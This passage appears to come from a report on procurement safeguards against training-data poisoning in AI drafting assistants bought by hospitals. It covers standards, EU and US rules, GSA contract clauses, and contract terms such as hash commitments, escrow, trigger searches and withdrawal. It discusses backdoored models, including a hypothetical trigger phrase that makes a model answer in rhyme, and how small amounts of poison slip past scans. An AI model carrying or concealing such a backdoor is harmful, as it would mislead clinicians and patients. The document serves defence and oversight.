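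The agencies concede that nobody can yet prescribe exact filtering methods. They want developers to attest to the methods they used and provide evidence, such as test results, that those methods work. No one certifies compliance with this guidance, so the hospital would have only documents to inspect. Test results are still much more useful than an assurance, especially if the vendor planted harmless pages in its own corpus and counted how many its filters caught.

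The supply-chain guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, first published in October 2025, recommends keeping outside data on isolated systems and scanning that data for poisoning before use. It also suggests asking vendors, "How do you ensure your training data has not been maliciously tampered with?", though the hospital gets only the vendor's answer. The agencies also tell buyers to put security requirements into contracts and to make sure that suppliers, and those suppliers' own suppliers, report incidents.

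NIST's SP 800-218A (2024) adds AI practices to the US government's framework for secure software development. It recommends that developers analyse training data for signs of poisoning before using them, track where the data came from when known, and document which data have no known origin. A hospital could ask for that last record to see which data the vendor cannot trace. The framework is voluntary and has no certificate of its own.

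ETSI, a European standards body, released its AI security standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026. The standard grew out of a British code of practice based on the realistic assumption that developers will usually discover poison in public data after training, if at all. Developers therefore have to document how they obtained and used public data. The record should include at least each page's address and the time of capture, so that the developer can check a reported attack against its own data. An assessor would look for these records and might examine a few, but would have no reason to search the corpus.

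Independent bodies routinely certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), a management standard that requires a company to set policies for AI, assign responsibilities, assess its risks and audit itself. Its controls cover how the company acquires data, judges its quality and records its origin, and its guidance mentions data poisoning as an example of a threat. The certifier interviews staff, reads records and checks a sample of the evidence that the controls operate.

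An ISO certificate covers only the activities named in its scope, which might include a company's customer-service products but not pretraining. The company can also exclude individual controls if it justifies the exclusions in its statement of applicability. A hospital should ask for the scope and the statement.

| Standard | Most useful requirement or advice on poisoning | What an outsider inspects |
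|---|---|---|
| NSA and partners | Evidence that the developer's filters work | Documents |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | Isolating and scanning outside data before use | The vendor's answers |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Analysing data for poison; listing data of unknown origin | Documents, if the developer shares them |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Recording each public page's address and capture time | Documents and controls |
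| ISO/IEC 42001 | Controls on acquiring data and recording their origin | Documents and controls |

A vendor could meet all five standards and still sell a poisoned model. It might have a policy of scanning its corpus, run the scan and keep the log, but miss 250 poisoned pages. An auditor could then correctly report that the control had operated. These standards are better at exposing a vendor that never ran the scan or can't say where half its data came from.

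### Existing laws and model clauses

The EU's AI Act gives some companies a right to private information about the models they use. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk AI system and the suppliers of its components must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to meet its legal duties. The article does not mention poisoning, but Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data and tampered pretrained components. The provider can therefore argue that its model supplier has to explain how it checked for both.

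This may not help with discharge letters. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that ranks emergency patients by urgency but not software that drafts letters, although a drafting tool could be high-risk if it also counted as a medical device. The hospital is also not a party to the agreement unless it is the provider. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so the hospital's lawyers would have to check which date applies to the product.

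Article 53 of the Act is probably more useful for now. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on those models documentation that includes the type and origin of the training data and how the developer curated it. Some openly released models are exempt. The company selling the hospital its assistant can ask for this documentation even if the assistant isn't high-risk, and the hospital can ask the company whether it did.

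Public hospitals in Europe can also borrow from the EU model contractual AI clauses, voluntary terms that a Commission-supported procurement network updated in March 2025. The version for high-risk systems provides for audits and turns the AI Act's data and cybersecurity requirements into contractual duties, and the cybersecurity requirements cover poisoning. This version is designed for purchases of finished systems, so a hospital that wanted someone to search an upstream developer's corpus would have to add that requirement itself.

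American federal purchasing rules have attracted more attention but do less about poisoning. Neither of two 2025 documents from the Office of Management and Budget requires vendors to search their training data for poisoned content. The April memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, deals mainly with competition, the government's rights in its data and a preference for American products. The December guidance requires contractors to supply documentation about their models, mostly to show that the models are not ideologically biased.

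The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing, has since written a contract clause for language models. GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contains nothing about poisoned training data. After a second draft in June, GSA issued the final text as a "class deviation", which lets contracting officers use the clause before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

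The clause mainly protects the data that agencies put into a model, which is a different problem from bad training data. None of the changes that lawyers and reporters describe in the final text adds a check for poisoned training data. In June, GSA asked for comments on foreign-controlled models whose changes "could covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). That wording describes a backdoor fairly well, but GSA was asking about who owns the model.

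Some of the clause's terms would still help a buyer worried about poisoning. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government may run its own automated tests and suspend use of a model at any time. The contractor must also report, within seven days, any change that materially weakens the model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful.

That duty to report applies only to changes. If a vendor discovers that a model it has supplied unchanged for a year was poisoned from the start, it could argue that it has nothing to report.

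Congress went further in the defence act for 2026, which names poisoning. The act became law on 18 December 2025, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in a tracker of AI legislation. Section 1512 required the Defense Department to set a security policy for its own AI within 180 days, or by mid-June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists data poisoning among the risks the policy must address. Section 1513 requires a security framework for AI that the department buys. The framework must cover risks in the systems' supply chains, "including counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks", as quoted by the law firm Freshfields.

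Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* explains that contractors have to comply once the department has developed this framework and written it into its procurement rules and its cybersecurity certification programme. Congress let the department decide what a contractor must do about poisoning. Certification programmes of this kind assess controls, so the assessor will probably ask how a contractor screens its data and who can alter it, but will probably not search the data for poisoning. A civilian hospital has no rights under either section, but it could copy the department's eventual requirements.

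### Why a warranty detects nothing

A private buyer therefore has to negotiate for most of what it wants. *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, by the British law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, recommends warranties about data integrity, data-handling duties, rights to audits or documents, deadlines for reporting incidents, performance standards and an explicit allocation of liability.

A warranty is a contractual promise that something is true, and the vendor may have to pay if it is false. Signing one changes nothing in the corpus or the model. It also gives the hospital no money until somebody has noticed the backdoor and shown that the vendor's data caused it. If poisoning has caused a loss, the hospital can expect to recover on average:

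expected recovery = P(noticed) × P(proved) × min(loss, cap)

Here P(proved) is the chance of proving the cause once somebody has noticed the problem, and the cap is the most the vendor must pay under the contract. With invented figures of a $2 million loss, a 50% chance of noticing, a 20% chance of proof and a $400,000 cap, the hospital's expected recovery is $40,000, or 2% of its loss. If the vendor had kept its corpus and the hospital had a right to have it searched, the chance of proof might rise to 80%, which would raise the expected recovery to $160,000.

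A warranty can make a vendor more careful, since it may have to pay for mistakes. How much more depends on the wording:

- *"The training data contain no poisoned documents."* No vendor of a model trained on web text can know this. A careful vendor will refuse to sign, so a buyer who insists may end up with a careless one.
- *"To the vendor's knowledge, the data contain no poisoned documents."* Like a certificate about known problems, this rewards a vendor for not looking.
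- *"Before training, the vendor scanned every document with the named detector and deleted everything it flagged."* An auditor can compare this with the vendor's logs.

The third promises less but gives the hospital something to check. It works best when it states the share of documents the vendor scanned and the share of planted test pages the detector caught. The NSA and its partners ask for this kind of evidence, but including it in a warranty is an inference from their advice.

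Penningtons Manches Cooper also suggests limiting the age of the documents used in training. That may keep a model's medical advice current, but it offers little protection against poisoning. A rule excluding documents from before 2026 would remove years of text written before Poison Fountain existed and keep text from the period in which it has been active.

### Terms that produce evidence

A vendor can give the hospital a *hash commitment* to its corpus on the day it signs the contract. The hospital stores the root of the hash tree, a few dozen characters, where the vendor can't change it. If the vendor learned of the poisoned pages in June and deleted them before an auditor arrived in July, the corpus would no longer match the root the hospital stored in March. The commitment should cover both the raw pages and the filtered text. It doesn't protect against a vendor that committed to a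 decoy corpus from the beginning.

*Retention* means the vendor keeps the corpus for as long as the hospital uses any model trained on it, and for some time afterwards. *Escrow* means a third party holds a copy. Software buyers already use escrow for source code, which the third party releases if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. Storing 44 terabytes, enough for 11 trillion tokens, would cost about $880 a month at two cents per gigabyte, so storage should not be a serious obstacle.

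The legal difficulties are greater. A person may have a right to make the vendor delete a page about them, and an escrow agent that copied web pages might need permission from the pages' owners. A vendor that has to delete a page could log the deletion and keep the page's hash, address and capture time. The proposal to use escrow for a training corpus is an inference from software practice, since none of the standards or clauses above includes it.

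An *independent search* lets the hospital ask about the corpus without seeing it. An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement could work as follows:

1. Recompute the root and compare it with the one the hospital received at signing.
2. Check that the index works and covers every stage of training.
3. Search for the suspected trigger and its variants.
4. Report how many documents contain it, when the crawler saved them and which models the vendor trained on them, without copying out any text.

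The auditor should keep the phrase secret until the third step, so that a dishonest vendor has no time to remove it from the index. The sequence is an inference from combining audit rights with hash commitments. It takes little effort when somebody already knows the trigger, but a contract cannot make unknown poison easier to detect.

A duty to give *notice* requires the vendor to tell the hospital when it finds poison. The GSA clause's 72-hour deadline for reporting a material violation is a reasonable model, but the contract needs a better trigger. The duty should cover any credible report of poison in data that went into the hospital's model or a model it descends from, whether or not the service has changed. Vendors may prefer to report only confirmed cases. That would avoid false alarms, but confirming a backdoor can take months, and the hospital might rather stop using the model for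 a week than wait.

| Term | Claim it supports | Vendor it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty about sources and screening | Source and cleanliness | Careless; dishonest only if somebody later proves the lie |
| Hash commitment at signing | Integrity | Careless, or dishonest if it alters the corpus later |
| Retention or escrow | Integrity and cleanliness | Careless, because it might delete the corpus |
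| Independent search | Source and cleanliness | Honest but unaware; careless |
| Notice of poison | Cleanliness, after the fact | Honest but unaware until someone reports the poison |
| Withdrawal or retraining | None, but limits further harm | All three, once somebody finds the poison |
| Liability | None, but moves the loss | All three, if the hospital can prove its case |

No row in the table supports the training claim, so the corpus an auditor searches may not be the one that produced the model. To check this, the contract would have to require training records and let an auditor repeat some of the training steps. That is realistic for a small adapter, but few developers would agree to it for pretraining, and checking only a sample of steps can still miss 250 poisoned documents.

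### Terms that limit the harm

Penningtons Manches Cooper points out that a model that has learned from poisoned data often has to be retrained, because there may be no simple patch. A company that trained an adapter on a few thousand bad examples can remove them and train the adapter again. But if the company only licenses the base model, it can't retrain that model itself, and the developer is unlikely to repeat a pretraining run for one customer, such as a hospital. A contractual promise of "retraining" may be worth very little unless it specifies who will do it, on which data and by when.

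*Withdrawal* is more practical. The hospital stops using the model at once, and while the vendor investigates, it supplies an earlier version or another developer's model. An earlier version helps only if its training data predates the poisoned text. Under GSA's March draft, contractors would give agencies 30 days with a major new version before withdrawing the old one. That is sensible for routine updates, but a hospital that has just found a backdoor needs a replacement it has already tested, which it could ask the vendor to keep ready.

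The GSA clause also shows how little liability a buyer may get a vendor to accept. The June draft left the limit on a contractor's decommissioning costs blank, and the final text sets it at 25% of the affected order, according to Will. That would be $100,000 on a $400,000 order. This covers removing the system after the government ends the contract for cause. A hospital would need a separate term for its larger losses, which could include rechecking thousands of letters and compensating patients.

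### A hospital that buys access through an API

In this example, a 400-bed hospital pays $400,000 a year for a drafting assistant. The vendor fine-tuned another developer's model, which the vendor can access only through an API. The hospital is one of many customers and can't persuade the developer to let an auditor examine its training corpus.

It can still ask the company for quite a lot:

- the name and exact version of the underlying model, with 30 days' notice of a planned change
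- the documentation that the developer supplies to companies building on its model
- a description of the fine-tuning data, a hash commitment to them and a log of how the company screened them
- permission to test the assistant with prompts that the hospital doesn't reveal in advance
- 72 hours' notice of any credible report of poison, including reports that reach the company from the developer
- the right to suspend use immediately and stop paying while it does so
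- up to five phrase searches a year, which the company must forward to the developer, reporting either the answer or the refusal

GSA's terms include both notice to contracting officers and tests that the government designs itself. The forwarded searches and the package as a whole are an inference. The hospital could learn something even from a refusal by comparing the developer with others that answered.

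If researchers published the marmalade phrase one morning, the hospital could run its own test that afternoon. Staff would send the assistant 20 ordinary requests containing the phrase. If it answered in rhyme, they would suspend it and review the letters it had written, using the hospital's record of which version ran on which dates. If it answered normally, they would ask for a search of the training data, because some backdoors don't activate every time.

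The contract matters more when only the developer knows about the poison. If the developer and the company each take the full 72 hours to pass on a warning, the hospital receives it after six days. At 150 letters a day, the assistant will have written 900 more letters by then. The company could shorten the wait by promising to forward such warnings the day it receives them.

These terms give the hospital reasonable protection against a careless company. The hospital has almost no power over the developer, because the two have no contract. If the developer is dishonest, the hospital can rely only on its own tests and whatever regulators can find out.

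### A hospital that holds the weights

A regional hospital group with its own servers, by contrast, pays a contractor to adapt an openly released model and will have the base model, the adapter and the software when the work is finished. The contractor trains the adapter on 20,000 example letters written by its staff and another company's model, so the letters contain no real patient data.

The group can require all the examples, which an API customer rarely gets. If 50 of them were poisoned, roughly the smallest number that reliably worked in Souly and colleagues' tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a reader would need a random sample of about 5.8% for a 95% chance of including at least one:

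1 − (1 − 0.058)^50 = 0.95

0.058 × 20,000 = 1,160 letters

Reading the letters at two minutes each would take about 39 hours, or one person's working week. The reader might still miss poison that looks harmless in any single example, but this audit is feasible for the hospital group, unlike reading 12 million web documents.

The contractor should also hand over the adapter's training code, settings and random seeds. A second company could then retrain the adapter from the same base model and compare the results, at a small fraction of the cost of pretraining. That would support the training claim for everything the contractor added. The group could hold back a fifth of the fee until the second company has finished and the base model's signature has been checked. None of the instruments above requires retraining an adapter as a condition of payment, so this suggestion is an inference.

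The base model is harder to cover by contract. Its developer normally offers the weights "as is", with no warranty, and may have no record of who downloaded them, so nobody is obliged to warn the group about poisoning. The contractor can, however, promise to watch for public warnings about the model and pass them on. No one else can switch off a file that is already on the group's servers, so the group needs a tested earlier version to go back to and its own procedure for withdrawing a model.

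The hospital group could avoid part of the problem by choosing a model whose developer has released the training data. The final GSA clause distinguishes a "fully open model", with public weights, code and datasets, from an "open-weight model", whose training code and data are not public. Contractors must apply the clause's foreign-control requirements to suppliers of open-weight models, but not to suppliers of fully open ones. GSA made this distinction for reasons of ownership and control, but it is also useful for poisoning, because anyone can search a fully open model's corpus without asking permission. The group would have to weigh that advantage against how well such a model writes letters.

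### What vendors object to

Vendors say the contents of a corpus and the filters used to build it are trade secrets. American buyers have already conceded much of this. GSA asked in its March draft only for documents contractors already had, under confidentiality, and said in its June draft that contractors need not disclose source code, weights or trade secrets, as Crowell & Moring notes.

A hospital can reply that it doesn't need the secret. A hash commitment reveals none of the text, and a count of documents that contain "marmalade lighthouse" reveals almost nothing about the rest of the corpus. Confidential searches are also possible. In 2024, as part of The New York Times's copyright lawsuit, OpenAI let the newspaper's lawyers and experts search its training data on computers it provided. The lawyers said they had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers erased some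 of their work, apparently by accident. An auditor should therefore store its results outside the vendor's computers.

The objection is stronger against unlimited searches. Someone who could get counts for a million phrases would learn a lot about which sites a developer favours. A fixed number of searches, run by an auditor who doesn't also work for the developer's competitors, addresses most of the objection.

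The same lawsuit illustrates a second worry, *copyright exposure*. A corpus that the vendor has kept, indexed and matched to web addresses is convenient evidence for anyone who claims the vendor copied their work. An auditor's report might also be used as evidence. The hospital can reduce the risk by asking for counts and dates without the owners' names, but no private agreement can prevent a court from ordering disclosure.

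This is the strongest objection, and some vendors will prefer to delete their corpora. They may not always be able to, because a company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence. If a vendor does delete its corpus, the hospital can ask an escrow agent to keep the page hashes so that the vendor can still check for known poisoned pages.

The third objection is that the vendor built its product on another company's model, never saw the training data, and can't make promises about it. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, explain that the June draft would have required contractors to pass duties on to everyone in the supply chain, including the model's developer, or to obtain attestations that those parties had met the requirements. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, called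 these duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who may have no contract with the companies that download their files and may not even know who they are.

An executive at Nvidia told GSA that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The final clause largely adopts this principle, and its duties now pass only to subcontractors that handle government data. That limit is reasonable for protecting the data, but it works badly for poisoning, because the company that chose the training text has the evidence and may never handle a customer's data.

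The vendor is right that its warranty about a corpus it has never seen would be little more than insurance. The hospital may want to buy that insurance, but it should not count it as evidence about the corpus. The vendor can honestly provide the name and version of the upstream model, the documents it received, and the questions it asked the developer, including those that went unanswered. If three companies offer the same kind of assistant and only one can supply this list, the hospital has a reason to prefer that company. The reason would be stronger if the upstream developer had also agreed to let an auditor search the corpus. The developer is more likely to agree to this for a large vendor, or for several hospitals buying together, than for a single hospital.
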